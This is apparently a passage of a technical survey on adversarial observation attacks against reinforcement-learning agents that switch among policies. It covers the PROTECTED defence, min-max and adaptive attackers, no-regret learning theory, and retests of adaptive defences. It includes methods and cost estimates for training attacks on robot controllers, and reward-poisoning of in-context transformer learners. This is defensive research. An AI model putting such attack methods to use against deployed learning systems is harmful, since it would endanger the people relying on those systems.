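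1. Measure the return of every policy under every attack found so far.
2. Treat these returns as a small zero-sum game, and solve it for the attacker's best probabilities and the victim's best mixture.
3. Train a new attack against that mixture.
4. If the new attack holds the mixture below the value of the small game, add it to the list and repeat. Otherwise stop.

Suppose the attacker starts with A alone. The victim's best response is to use π2 every time, which earns 8. Training an attack against π2 produces B. With A and B on the list, the attacker's best strategy chooses each with probability 1/2, the victim's best mixture is 3/8 and 5/8, and the value is 5. A third round of training finds no attack that lowers this mixture's expected reward below 5, so the method stops at the optimum.

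Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) apply the same idea to deep reinforcement learning, where training finds only approximate best responses. If training misses a stronger attack, the method can stop too early. It may also train many attacks that the optimal mix doesn't need.

### When the attacker can't see which policy is running

Multiplicative weights and double oracle both train attacks against a mixture of policies, which is harder than training against one policy. Each policy gives the attacker a different MDP, with its own transition probabilities and rewards. In each episode, the attacker faces one of the K MDPs, drawn at random. It sees the state but not which MDP was drawn, so its problem is partially observable. Operations researchers call this a multi-model MDP, and reinforcement learning researchers call it a latent MDP.

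For an attack without memory, the backward recursion for V_h no longer works. To choose the best false state in state s, the attacker needs to know how likely each policy is to be running when the robot reaches s. Those probabilities depend on the false states the attacker showed earlier, so it can't solve the last step first and work backwards.

A small example shows how hard the problem can be. A robot passes through n states in a row and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the end without falling. In the i-th state, the attacker shows the robot one of two fake states, which stand for setting a variable xᵢ to true or false. Each policy has a condition such as "x₁ is true, or x₄ is false, or x₇ is true", and it makes the robot fall as soon as one part of the condition holds. The attacker can keep every policy's reward at 0 only if one setting of the variables satisfies every condition.

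Deciding whether such a setting exists is 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. Memory doesn't help this attacker, because all policies behave identically until the robot falls, and the attacker can gain nothing afterwards. Finding a best response to a mixture is therefore NP-hard when the number of policies can grow, and so is solving the min-max problem.

If the learner doesn't know the K MDPs and never finds out which one it faced, the number of episodes it needs can grow exponentially with K. A white-box attacker largely avoids this problem because it can simulate each policy and knows which one produced each training episode.

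The attacker can draw a policy from the mixture for each training episode and update the attack to lower the average return. The attack network must not receive the policy's label, but PPO's value network, which predicts future reward, can use the label because the attacker doesn't need that network after training.

PA-AD needs a further change because its actor uses the victim's network to find the false state. If the actor always uses the running policy's network, the attack assumes that the attacker can see which policy was drawn. In the three-attack example, that assumption lowers the victim's return from 5 to 2. An attacker who can't see the draw could have the director pick a target action for each policy, and have the actor look for the false state that brings the policies' actions closest to their targets overall. With five policies, the director would choose 40 numbers for Ant, still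 far fewer than SA-RL's 111, but 30 for Walker2d, more than SA-RL's 17.

An attacker with memory may be able to quickly identify which policy the victim is using. Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker can observe the victim's actions, and the MuJoCo victims in their tests act deterministically. A white-box attacker can therefore calculate the action each policy would take on the false state it has just shown, and compare these with the action the victim takes. One step out of 1,000 is enough to identify the policy unless two policies choose the same action.

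If the victim's actions are partly random, the attacker can instead update the probability of each policy after every step. It can give these probabilities to its network along with the state, which turns the problem back into an MDP.

An attacker who sees the victim's actions has little need for the min-max objective if the victim is deterministic and keeps one policy for the whole episode. The attacker can train an ordinary attack on each policy, identify the running policy at the first step and use the matching attack. This should hold the victim to roughly the return of its most robust policy. The min-max attack is the right choice for attackers that can't respond to the victim's behaviour during the episode, such as those in Liu and colleagues' definition.

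### What the attack costs

For the three smaller robots, Liu and colleagues train each ordinary attack for 5 million simulator steps, divided into 2,441 updates of about 2,048 steps each. The alternating procedure also has to test the policies before every update. With five policies, ten episodes per policy and 1,000 steps per episode, each round of tests takes 50,000 steps, and 2,441 rounds take about 122 million. Training brings the total to about 127 million steps, roughly 25 times as many as an ordinary attack. The total doubles for Ant, where ordinary training takes 10 million steps. It is lower if the robot often falls, which ends the episode early.

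Trying different settings multiplies the amount of training. Liu and colleagues trained 108 attacks for each type of victim and reported the strongest. At 5 million steps per attack, that is 540 million steps, but at 127 million steps per attack it would be 13.7 billion.

Most of these tests are probably unnecessary. In the example, π2 stays the best policy for the first seven updates, so testing before each of them adds no information. Testing once every 20 updates would take about 6 million steps instead of 122 million. The attacker could also run a single episode per policy, or stop testing a policy once it is clearly behind. When the policies earn 1 and 7.4, a few episodes may be enough to tell which is better. PROTECTED's training also looks for the best existing policy at every update, but it takes only about twice as long as earlier defences. This suggests that Liu and colleagues evaluated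 each policy with much less computation than ten full episodes would need.

Reusing episodes from earlier versions of the attack has limited benefit because the attacker would have to reweight each one by how much more or less likely the new attack is to produce it. If the new attack is 1% more likely to make each choice in an episode, that episode's weight after 1,000 steps is about 21,000, and a few episodes dominate the estimate.

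The approach that needs the least computation has no separate tests. The attacker keeps a running mixture, draws a policy from it for each batch of training, and uses the rewards from that batch to update both the attack and the mixture. This resembles the method Lin and colleagues analyse. In their experiments on training robust image classifiers, updating both sides together gave better accuracy for the same computing time than taking 20 steps on the inner problem before each outer step. However, a batch of 2,048 steps contains only about two full episodes, so the mixture would be very noisy.

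The table compares roughly how much computation the methods need for five policies on Walker2d. The figures for double oracle and multiplicative weights include 50 test episodes per policy for each new attack.

| Method | Simulator steps |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attack on one policy | 5 million |
| Running mixture without separate tests | 5 million |
| Alternating, ten episodes per policy every 20 updates | 11 million |
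| Alternating, one episode per policy at every update | 17 million |
| Separate attack on each policy, for an attacker who can identify the policy | 25 million |
| Double oracle, six rounds | 32 million |
| Alternating, ten episodes per policy at every update | 127 million |
| Multiplicative weights, 30 rounds | 158 million |

The totals assume that an attack on several policies needs no more updates than an attack on one. It may well need more, because progress against one policy can undo progress against another. Double oracle and multiplicative weights both train many attacks, and starting each new attack from an earlier one could reduce the training they need.

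Whichever method the attacker uses, they need to test the finished attack on fresh episodes, because picking the lowest of 108 noisy results makes an attack look stronger than it is. Running all five policies for 50 episodes each takes 250,000 steps, which is 5% of the steps needed to train one ordinary attack.

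## What can an attacker gain by changing the attack as the victim adapts?

Under the min-max objective, the attacker uses one attack, possibly randomised, in every episode. A white-box attacker that knows the victim's mixture ωᵗ before episode t can instead choose a new attack νᵗ to exploit that mixture. It can work out ωᵗ without reading the victim's memory by recording which policy ran in each earlier episode and the reward that policy earned, then repeating the victim's calculation.

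### The lowest average an attacker can force

Let v be the value of the game between the policy set and the available attacks, which is 5 in the three-attack example. Suppose the attacker uses any sequence of attacks ν¹ to ν^T. Drawing one of them at random would be a randomised attack, and against every randomised attack some policy in the set earns at least v. So some policy would have averaged at least v over these T episodes. The victim's average falls short of that policy's by no more than its average regret, which gives

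average return ≥ v − average regret.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove this in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* for all games in which the two players' payoffs add up to a constant. They call the attacker the "optimizer" and the victim the "learner", and the optimizer knows that the learner has low regret.

An attacker who reacts to earlier episodes complicates the argument, because its attacks depend on the victim's random draws. EXP3 still satisfies one form of the regret bound, as long as the attacker chooses νᵗ before the victim draws its policy for episode t. For each policy, this form compares the victim's expected total with the expected total that policy would have earned against the attacks that actually occurred. This bound is enough for the guarantee, because averaging the attacks over both the episodes and the victim's draws still gives a single randomised attack.

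With two policies and returns between 0 and 10, EXP3's average regret over 800 episodes is at most 0.83, so no attacker can push the expected average return below 4.17. Over 22 episodes or fewer, the bound gives no guarantee. Chance also affects the return in any single run, and *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) bounds this effect when both players adapt. In this example, with 95% confidence, chance lowers the 800-episode average by at most 0.87 beyond the regret in that run.

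The value v depends on what the attacker can do within an episode. If the attacker can recognise the running policy after a few steps, as in attack D earlier, v drops from 5 to 2.8, and the guarantee drops with it.

### Best responses to the current weights

If the victim uses π1 with probability w, the most harmful attack is A when w is above 3/8 and B when it is below. The victim then earns

5 − 8 |w − 3/8|.

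At the initial weight of w = 1/2, the victim earns 4, which is one point below the value of 5. The victim earns 4.8 at w = 0.4, and the attacker has no advantage left at w = 3/8.

An attacker that sees the victim's weights on its policies doesn't need to randomise. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) show in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that in a zero-sum game, playing a deterministic best response every round earns the optimizer at least the value of the game. Its total payoff is also within the learner's regret of what the best possible sequence would earn, even if that sequence can include randomised choices. The attacker therefore doesn't need to train a network to represent a randomised attack. Training a new attack before every episode would be far too slow, but the attacker can prepare several in advance, for example with double oracle, and measure each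 policy's return under each attack. It can then find the best response among them with a few multiplications.

How long the advantage lasts depends on how fast the victim learns. Hedge is the simplest case to calculate. It is a form of multiplicative weights with the same exponential weighting as EXP3, but it assumes the victim finds out after each episode what every policy would have earned, which a real victim wouldn't know. Each episode of attack A lowers π1's total by 8 relative to π2's, and each episode of attack B raises it by 8. The odds of choosing π1 over π2 are therefore divided by e^(8η) after each episode of A and multiplied by e^(8η) after each episode of B.

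With a standard learning rate for 800 episodes, that factor is about 1.07. The best-responding attacker uses A eight times in a row, while the victim's expected return climbs from 4 to 4.92. The weight on π1 then drops just below 3/8, and the attacker alternates between B and A from then on, which holds the victim's average return to 4.94. The table gives the victim's average return over runs of different lengths, with the learning rate set for each length.

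| Episodes | Lowest average that Hedge's regret bound allows | Average under best responses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.14 | 4.42 |
| 100 | 4.41 | 4.81 |
| 800 | 4.79 | 4.93 |

An attacker that ignores the weights and chooses between A and B by flipping a fair coin holds the victim to 5 in every row. Reacting to the weights lowers that figure by 0.58 per episode in the shortest run and 0.07 in the longest. A victim with only a few episodes has to change its weights in large steps, which keeps them further from 3/8. EXP3 learns only from the policy it ran, so its weights also vary randomly, but by a rough calculation its average over 800 episodes is about 4.92, close to Hedge's figure.

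### Why the attacks have to average out

Over the 800 episodes, the best-responding attacker uses A 404 times and B 396 times, which is almost exactly the optimal fifty-fifty mix, although it never randomises. As with the randomised attack trained against a simulated victim, this is because each best response holds the victim to v or less, so no policy can earn more against a random draw from the past attacks than v plus the victim's average regret. In the example, π2 would have earned 5.03 against this mix and π1 4.95.

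Freund and Schapire proved in 1999 that multiplicative weights reaches the value of a zero-sum game against an arbitrary opponent, as *Multiplicative weights, equalizers, and P=PPAD* (2016) recounts. Perdomo and Singer build on their work to show that if the opponent plays best responses, both sides' averages are close to optimal. Even when the averages settle, the weights in individual episodes may keep moving, and in some games the learning rule pushes those weights away from the optimal mix.

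An attacker who wants to hold the victim below v has little freedom to depart from the optimal mix. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, write this as a budget. For a switching victim, it is

v × T − victim's total = regret − T × [M(ν̄) − v],

where ν̄ draws one of the T attacks at random and M(ν̄) is the return of the best policy against it. The victim's regret is what the attacker can spend, and the last term is the cost of an unbalanced mix. Suppose the attacker uses A in 60% of the episodes and B in the rest. π2 then earns 5.6 on average, so the mix costs the attacker 0.6 per episode. Hedge's average regret over 800 episodes is at most 0.21, so this attacker can't hold the victim below 5. To have any chance of doing so with A and B, it must use A in between 48% and 53% of the episodes.

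The order of the attacks also matters. If the attacker switches between A and B every 100 episodes, the mix is balanced, but a victim that tracks the changes can average almost 9. The drone that Panda and Guo describe might manage this because it gives less weight to old evidence.

Hedge adapts slowly when the attack changes because it weighs all episodes equally. At the end of the first A block, it uses π2 almost every time and earns nearly 8. When B begins, π1 is 800 points behind π2 and needs the whole block to catch up, so the victim earns little more than 2 for most of the block. Its average over the run is 4.98. Slow alternation therefore gains the attacker almost nothing against a victim that never forgets, and loses the attacker up to 4 per episode against one that adapts quickly.

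### Steering the weights over many episodes

A best response to the current weights ignores how it changes the weights for later episodes. An attacker who plans ahead can treat the victim's running totals as the state of a new decision problem, in which one step is a whole episode. Let S be the list of totals, ω(S) the mixture the victim computes from them, and S′ the totals after the next episode. The lowest total return to which the attacker can hold the victim from episode t onwards is

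W_t(S) = min over ν of { J(ω(S), ν) + E[ W_{t+1}(S′) ] },

with W_{T+1} = 0. This has the same form as the recursion for attacking a single fixed policy, except that the "actions" are now complete attacks. Only the differences between totals affect the mixture, so the state of a victim with five policies has four numbers. If the attacker has a list of prepared attacks and a table of returns, it can plan approximately without running the simulator again.

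In the example with Hedge and 800 episodes, the attacker's best plan is to alternate A and B from the first episode, which keeps the weights near fifty-fifty, and then use A in each of the last eight episodes. Before those last eight, the victim earns 5.87 in each B episode, which is more than the value, but only 4 in each A episode. Over each pair of A and B episodes, the victim's total falls short of 10 by 8 times the change in w between them, and w changes most when it is near ½. Planning lowers the victim's total by 57 points relative to the value, compared with 54 for best responses, so on a total of nearly 4,000, planning ahead gains the attacker little.

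Guo and Mu (2023), in *The Optimal Strategy against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games*, prove that this pattern is typical of zero-sum games in which each player has two options and neither option is always better. Apart from a short final stretch, the optimal sequence repeats a cycle of the same length as the one that best responses settle into. In a 700-round game with a value of 0.6, best responses repeat a five-round cycle and earn the optimizer 0.6421 per round. The optimizer plays its two actions in exactly the optimal proportions, 60% and 40%, so the gain comes entirely from their timing.

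In larger games, the attacker can gain in two ways. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) separates them by comparing Hedge with a version that updates its weights continuously. Against continuous updates, the attacker does best with one fixed mix of actions and gains at most ln(m)/η in total over the game's value, where m is the number of options the learner has. The attacker gains this because the learner starts out using options that are bad against that mix and needs time to drop them. When the learner updates in separate rounds, changing the mix can add up to ηT/2 if payoffs lie between −1 and 1, because the learner always responds one round late.

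If only two of a victim's five policies do best against the optimal attack, the fixed-mix gain approaches ln(5/2)/η. For 800 episodes with a standard learning rate, that is about seven times the maximum return of one episode, or less than 1% of the maximum when averaged over all episodes. In the three-attack example, the fixed-mix gain is zero because both policies do equally well against the optimal mix, so all of the attacker's gain comes from the victim's delay.

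Assos and colleagues exploit the delay by splitting an optimal mix into two strategies that average to it and using them in turn, as A and B alternate above. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extend both results to a large family of learning rules that includes Hedge. A victim can't prevent this by changing its learning rate, because a slow learner keeps bad policies for longer and a fast one overreacts to the latest attack. Even at the best learning rate, the attacker's total gain is on the order of √T, so the average gain shrinks as 1/√T.

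These results mostly assume that the learner sees what every option would have earned, but a switching victim sees only one noisy return per episode. Noise alone doesn't protect the victim. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis find gains of order √T even when random errors disturb the learner's totals and the optimizer never sees those errors, provided the learner's average response to the optimal mix is itself exploitable. But their noise, unlike EXP3's errors, doesn't depend on what the learner chose. In experiments for *No Coin Left Behind* in which the learner saw only the payoffs it received, the clear patterns predicted by the theory disappeared, probably because of sampling noise. The small gains calculated above may therefore be hard to detect in a real test.

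### Attackers who want something other than a low return

An attacker may want something other than to minimize the victim's return. It may want a drone to land in a particular field, or its objective may include a penalty for each perturbation. The game is then no longer zero-sum, and the guarantee on the victim's return places no comparable limit on the attacker's gain.

Deng and colleagues compare the optimizer's payoff with the Stackelberg value, which is what it would get by announcing a mixed strategy and letting the other player respond optimally. Under mild conditions, an optimizer can get arbitrarily close to this value per round against any learner with low regret. Against some learners it can get more, by a total amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, but only if the learner has at least three options. They prove that this happens in some games when the learner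 is "mean-based", meaning that it rarely uses an option whose total payoff has fallen far behind. Common versions of EXP3 and multiplicative weights are mean-based.

The slow alternation between A and B shows where such a gain can come from. The victim keeps using π2 long after B has made it a bad choice, because π2 built up a large lead during the A block. In a zero-sum game, building up that lead hurts the attacker, because it means letting the victim earn nearly 8. An attacker with other goals may be able to build up the lead with little or no loss and then benefit from the victim's slow response.

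A victim can prevent this by using a rule with low swap regret. Ordinary regret compares the victim with one policy used in every episode. Swap regret also compares it with a version of itself that replaces one policy with another throughout, for example by using π1 in every episode where the victim used π2. Deng and colleagues prove that against such a learner, the optimizer's average can't stay above the Stackelberg value in the long run.

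Finding the best sequence is also harder outside zero-sum games. Assos and colleagues consider a learner who always picks the option with the best total so far. They prove that, unless P = NP, no method can get as close to the optimum as desired in time polynomial in the problem size and the precision. Their proof only needs to distinguish a best total of T from one of T − 1. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove a much larger gap for mean-based learners in general. Every efficient method must sometimes fall short of the optimum by a fixed amount per round, even if the optimizer may randomise. The number of options in their games grows with T, so the result doesn't rule out finding good plans efficiently against a victim with five policies.

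### Policy regret

In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) define policy regret, which measures each policy by the reward it would have received once the attacker had reacted to it. They prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee that its average policy regret shrinks to zero against an attacker with unlimited memory.

Suppose π1 and π2 both earn 10 when the observations are left alone. An attacker secretly picks one of the two policies and does nothing until the victim uses the other. From the next episode on, it chooses between attacks A and B with equal probability in every episode. Whatever rule the victim follows, its first choice is wrong half the time, and it then averages 5 when it would have earned 10 by using the other policy from the start. The victim's ordinary regret is still close to zero, because both policies average 5 once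 the random attacks have started.

The victim can overcome an adaptive attack if the attacker remembers only the last m episodes. In Arora and colleagues' method, the victim keeps the same policy for a block of more than m episodes and treats each block as one round of an ordinary bandit problem. By the later episodes of a block, the attacker remembers only the current policy, so the victim learns how much reward that policy gets in the long run.

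The same method can do very badly against a hostile attacker. Suppose the attacker remembers one episode, and uses A if π1 ran last and B if π2 did. A victim that draws each policy with probability ½ in every episode averages 5, because the attacker can't predict the next policy from the last one. If the victim instead keeps each policy for 20 episodes, π1 earns almost nothing and π2 earns about 2, so the victim settles on π2 and averages 2. Its policy regret is nearly zero, since using π2 throughout would also have earned 2, but it earns 3 less per episode than it would by choosing at random each time.

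In zero-sum games, low ordinary regret guarantees the victim nearly v even when the attacker adapts, so *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) goes too far in arguing that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary. Policy regret is more useful when the attacker would leave some policies alone, because the victim may be able to earn much more than v by using those policies. An attacker that only wants to minimise the victim's return has no reason to leave any policy alone.

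### Experiments with reactive attackers

The closest experiments attack victims that learn in ways other than switching among policies. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) studies a transformer that learns at test time without changing its parameters, by using the record of its past choices and rewards to pick each action. In the main test, the transformer chooses among five slot machines for 500 steps, and the attacker can alter the reward it sees in 40% of the steps, with a penalty for large changes.

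One kind of attacker adds a fixed amount to each machine's reported reward. The other is itself a transformer, which sets each reported reward based on the victim's past choices and true rewards. The researchers also trained two versions of the victim to resist attacks, one against each kind of attacker. The table gives the true reward each victim lost compared with always using the best machine, averaged over ten repetitions. Choosing machines at random would lose about 167. The attackers in the last row trained against Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method, and those in the other rows trained against the hardened transformer.

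| Victim | No attack | Fixed shifts | Reactive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer hardened against fixed shifts | 13.8 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| Transformer hardened against reactive attackers | 21.3 | 38.0 | 37.1 |
| Transformer without hardening | 12.1 | 61.6 | 97.9 |
| Thompson sampling | 9.1 | 94.3 | 104.2 |

The effect is largest in the first row, where a victim that copes well with fixed shifts loses almost four times as much to an attacker that reacts. Hardening the victim against reactive attackers reduces the loss to 37.1, but makes it do worse in the other two conditions. Thompson sampling does so badly under fixed shifts that a reactive attacker has little left to gain, and the difference of about 10 is well within the margin of error. A defence tested only against attackers that don't react can therefore look much safer than it is.

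These numbers don't carry over directly to PROTECTED, because they come from an attack that falsifies the rewards the victim learns from. An observation attacker changes what the victim sees but leaves its rewards true, and the regret bound depends on those rewards being true. If the attacker could falsify returns, it could use A in every episode and report a return of 10 for π1 and 0 for π2. The victim would shift to π1 and actually earn 0, far below the value of 5. A switching victim therefore needs a reward signal that the attacker can't tamper with, even if its other sensors are exposed.

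*An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) presents something closer to an observation attack. The victims are recommendation-style systems that receive a description of each option, choose one, and keep learning from the result. The attacker alters the descriptions within a budget. It can't see the victim's parameters or rewards, so it fits a model to the victim's recent choices and refits it at regular intervals as the victim changes. Across three datasets and five kinds of victim, this attack caused 2.8 times as much regret as the baseline attacks. The attacks also differ in other ways, including how they choose which rounds to attack, so the figure doesn't isolate the benefit of adapting to the victim's changes.

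Neither experiment tests an observation attacker that responds to the victim's weights over a set of finished policies. Liu and colleagues do vary the attack during their tests of PROTECTED, by turning it on and off. The only figures so far for an attacker that best-responds to the weights come from calculations like those for the three-attack example, which suggest that it would gain most in the first few episodes.

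## How well do switching victims hold up in the tests done so far?

Most of the evidence on switching victims under observation attacks comes from Liu and colleagues' tests of PROTECTED. They used four MuJoCo robots, gave the victim five policies for each, and compared it with three static defences. ATLA-PPO trains one policy in alternation with SA-RL attacks, and PA-ATLA-PPO does the same with PA-AD attacks. WocaR-PPO needs no attacker, because it trains a network to estimate the policy's worst-case future reward.

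### PROTECTED against fixed attacks

Every victim faced five conditions: no attack, random noise, SA-RL, PA-AD and robust SARSA (RS). RS learns to predict how much reward follows each of the victim's actions, then pushes the victim at every step towards an action with a low predicted reward. Scores are averages over 50 episodes, and those for SA-RL and PA-AD come from the strongest of 108 trained attacks. Training runs vary a lot, so Liu and colleagues report the median of 21 agents.

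WocaR-PPO was the best of the three static defences under PA-AD on every robot.

| Robot | PROTECTED, no attack | WocaR-PPO, no attack | PROTECTED, PA-AD | WocaR-PPO, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,652 | 3,616 | 2,896 | 2,579 |
| Walker2d | 6,319 | 4,156 | 5,803 | 2,722 |
| Halfcheetah | 7,095 | 6,032 | 4,411 | 4,269 |
| Ant | 5,769 | 5,596 | 4,312 | 3,164 |

PROTECTED had the highest score in 19 of the 20 combinations of robot and condition. The exception was Halfcheetah under SA-RL, where PROTECTED scored 5,089 and WocaR-PPO scored 5,365.

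Some of these leads are too small to be reliable. PROTECTED's returns on Halfcheetah under PA-AD had a standard deviation of 718, so its lead of 142 has a standard error of about 100 and could be due to chance. On Hopper, SA-RL did more damage than PA-AD to both victims and cut PROTECTED's lead from 317 to 136, which could also be due to chance. Under the strongest attack that Liu and colleagues tried, PROTECTED is clearly ahead only on Walker2d and Ant.

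PROTECTED was already more than 2,000 points ahead on Walker2d without an attack, which explains part of its lead under attack. The attack also reduced its return by less, 8% compared with 35% for WocaR-PPO. On Halfcheetah, the attack reduced PROTECTED's return by more, 38% compared with 29% for WocaR-PPO.

A second table in the same paper gives PROTECTED's median under PA-AD as 4,239 on Walker2d and 4,273 on Ant. Both figures and their standard deviations exactly match the best WocaR-PPO agent's scores in the row above, so they are probably copying errors. If they were correct, the result for Ant would hardly change, but the lead on Walker2d would fall from 3,081 to 1,517.

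Liu and colleagues also varied the strength of the random noise. As the noise grew stronger, PROTECTED's return fell more slowly than those of PA-ATLA-PPO and WocaR-PPO, except on Hopper, where the three were nearly equal at the highest noise levels.

### Is it the switching or the policies?

A switching victim can outperform a static one either because it switches or because its policies are better. To separate these explanations, Liu and colleagues put the three static defences into one policy set and let a victim switch among them with the same EXP3 rule. The table shows the results under PA-AD.

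| Robot | WocaR-PPO alone | Set of three static defences | PROTECTED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,579 | 2,627 | 2,896 |
| Walker2d | 2,722 | 3,158 | 5,803 |
| Halfcheetah | 4,269 | 4,328 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 3,164 | 3,246 | 4,312 |

Switching among the earlier defences added 436 points on Walker2d and less than 100 on each of the other robots. Switching among PROTECTED's policies instead added another 2,645 on Walker2d and 1,066 on Ant. The earlier defences outscored PROTECTED's policies in only one of 20 comparisons, Halfcheetah under SA-RL, where they scored 5,369. Switching therefore gains little unless the policies are suited to it. All three earlier defences target the same worst case, so they may well share weaknesses.

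The comparison doesn't show that PROTECTED's victim needs to switch, because one of its five policies might be good enough alone. The tests of set size don't show this either. Under PA-AD, sets of three, five and seven policies earned progressively more on all four robots, and three policies were enough to beat the static defences. But each new policy continues training from the one before it, so the larger sets also contain better-trained policies. For Ant, the third policy had trained for 10 million steps in total and the seventh for 20 million.

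A direct check would be to run each policy as a static victim, train attacks against it alone, and compare the most robust policy with the whole set. Liu and colleagues do not report this check.

### What did the attacks try to minimise?

Liu and colleagues propose the min-max objective in their theory, but their description of the experiments doesn't state which objective the 108 attacks used.

The instructions that Liu and colleagues published with their code suggest that the attacks targeted the whole set of victim policies. The training command for SA-RL and PA-AD lists seven victims, turns on an option named "attack-multiple-victims", and produces one attack network for the whole list. It also sets the victims' learning rate to zero so that they stay fixed. It is unclear from the instructions whether each update lowered the return of the best policy or the average return of all seven.

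Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, retested PROTECTED and describe it differently, with a separate PA-AD attacker for each policy. The paper and the instructions therefore leave it unclear whether the reported scores come from min-max attacks.

The difference could be large. In the three-attack example, the victim's return is 6 under the best deterministic min-max attack, but at least 8 under an attack on the average or on a single policy. The published test command also loads only one attack network, so it doesn't cover an attacker who draws from several attacks, which would lower the return in the example to 5. PROTECTED's 5,803 on Walker2d is therefore an upper estimate of its worst case, and these tests don't show how far it is above the true value.

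### Attacks that turn on and off

The tests with changing attacks used only Ant. In one series, a PA-AD attack alternated with no attack at regular intervals of 100 to 1,000 episodes. In another, the attack had a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 of turning on or off every 50 episodes. PROTECTED earned a higher average reward than two static defences in every case. Its weights shifted visibly after each change, so it was responding to the attack. Liu and colleagues had expected frequent changes to be harder for it, but its lead grew as changes became more likely.

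PROTECTED beats the static defences on Ant even when the attack is always on or always off, so beating them here is a fairly easy test. If the attack is on half the time, WocaR-PPO averages 4,380. One PROTECTED policy earns 4,312 under attack, and a victim that always used it would match WocaR-PPO if that policy earned just 4,448 without an attack. Comparing PROTECTED with the best single policy in its own set, as regret does, would be more informative, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

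The attack also followed a schedule that did not depend on the victim. These tests show that the victim can track a change in conditions, but an attacker who reads the weights could time the changes to hurt the victim.

### The cost of adapting

PROTECTED's main scores appear to measure the victim after it has finished adapting. Liu and colleagues plot the adaptation separately and report that the victim finds its best policy within 800 episodes. In Walker2d, 800 full-length episodes last 6,400 simulated seconds, or nearly two hours.

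Belaire and colleagues object that this is impractical for self-driving cars and industrial control, where a system can't be allowed to crash in order to learn about an attacker. They also criticise the rule for changing its weights only between episodes, even though the victim could respond to its observations at every step.

Their own defence, A3B, is a static victim trained to consider which true states could have produced the current observation. It gives more weight to states in which an attacker would gain a lot by showing that observation. Training then penalises actions that would earn much less in those states than in the observed one.

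These are PROTECTED's scores under PA-AD without adaptation, when it draws all its policies with equal probability, and after ten episodes of adaptation.

| Robot | PROTECTED, no adaptation | PROTECTED, ten episodes | A3B | WocaR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,210 | 3,221 | 2,580 | 2,387 |
| Walker2d | 4,480 | 5,520 | 4,931 | 3,895 |
| Halfcheetah | 2,331 | 4,522 | 4,478 | 4,148 |
| Ant | 3,103 | 4,186 | 3,205 | 2,779 |

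Without adaptation, PROTECTED scored below A3B on every robot, and below WocaR-PPO on Hopper and Halfcheetah. After ten episodes it scored above both on every robot, although by only 44 points on Halfcheetah. It improved much faster than the theory guarantees, since the regret bound for five policies is vacuous until episode 33.

Ten episodes of adaptation did not always raise the victim's score. On Walker2d, the victim scored 3,410 with adaptation and 3,887 without it under MAD, an attack that pushes the victim's action away from its normal choice at each step. The difference may be due to chance, since the standard deviations are around 500, but a victim that changes its weights quickly can also settle on a poor policy after a few lucky episodes.

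The ten-episode scores on Hopper and Halfcheetah are higher than the 2,896 and 4,411 that Liu and colleagues report for a fully adapted victim, probably because the attacks differed. Belaire and colleagues trained each PA-AD attack for 500 episodes (at most 500,000 steps), while Liu and colleagues used 5 million steps on these two robots and picked the strongest of 108 attacks. The two sets of scores therefore can't be combined into one learning curve.

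The Halfcheetah figure of 2,331, which makes adaptation look most valuable, may also be unreliable. Another of Belaire and colleagues' tables gives the same number and standard deviation as the score for Ant under MAD, for a version of PROTECTED without memory. The number next to it is repeated too, so at least one of the tables probably contains a copying error.

These results partly address the objection. Belaire and colleagues themselves found that PROTECTED converged in fewer than 800 episodes in most environments, and that under PA-AD it overtook the static defences within ten. However, adapting over several episodes doesn't help when a failure in the first one, such as a car crash, is already too harmful.

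A defender could reduce the early risk by starting the victim with the mixture of policies that has the best worst-case return, instead of with equal probabilities. In the three-attack example, this raises the guarantee for the first episode from 4 to 5. However, the victim would then take longer to discover a policy that started with little weight. Where a failure does little harm, as when a warehouse robot drops a parcel, a few hundred episodes of learning may be acceptable anyway.

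Belaire and colleagues left PROTECTED out of their tests with two other attacks, one that chooses when to attack and one that looks several steps ahead for critical moments. Both are designed for a fixed victim, and the researchers considered it unclear how to compare an adapting victim fairly. Under the min-max objective, one way to do so is to train the attack against the victim's whole set of policies, then freeze the attack and let the victim adapt.

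### Lessons from adaptive image classifiers

Researchers have already proposed many defences for image classifiers that adapt at test time. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, retested nine of them on CIFAR-10. Some clean up each image before classifying it, and others adjust the network to the image. All nine were less robust than their developers had reported, and none was significantly better than static defences.

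One defence repeatedly adjusts the image until the classifier gives consistent answers to altered copies of it. Its reported accuracy under attack was 51%, but it fell to 3.7% in the retest. Four others made an already robust classifier slightly worse. For one of these, the developers had reported 57.8%, but the retest gave 52.2%, compared with 53.9% for the classifier without the defence. The defences also took 2 to 518 times as much computing time per image.

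Many of the original tests built their attacks on the static classifier and then tried them on the adaptive one. Some used a popular attack tool that returns the original image when it fails, so most of the supposedly attacked images were unchanged. Croce and colleagues instead attacked the complete defence in most cases, although a stronger attack on the static classifier was enough for the defence that scored 52.2%. For the defence that fell to 3.7%, they computed how to fool the classifier at every stage of the clean-up and averaged the results, pushing all the intermediate images towards a wrong answer.

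An attack trained on one policy of a switching victim ignores the part of the defence that adapts, which is also the flaw in an attack built on the static classifier. The consequences probably differ, because an image defence can damage the input it is meant to repair, while a victim that switches among finished policies ends up doing nearly as well as its best policy against any fixed attack. If PROTECTED did badly in a test with a stronger attack, the test would probably show that its best policy under that attack is no better than an ordinary robust policy.

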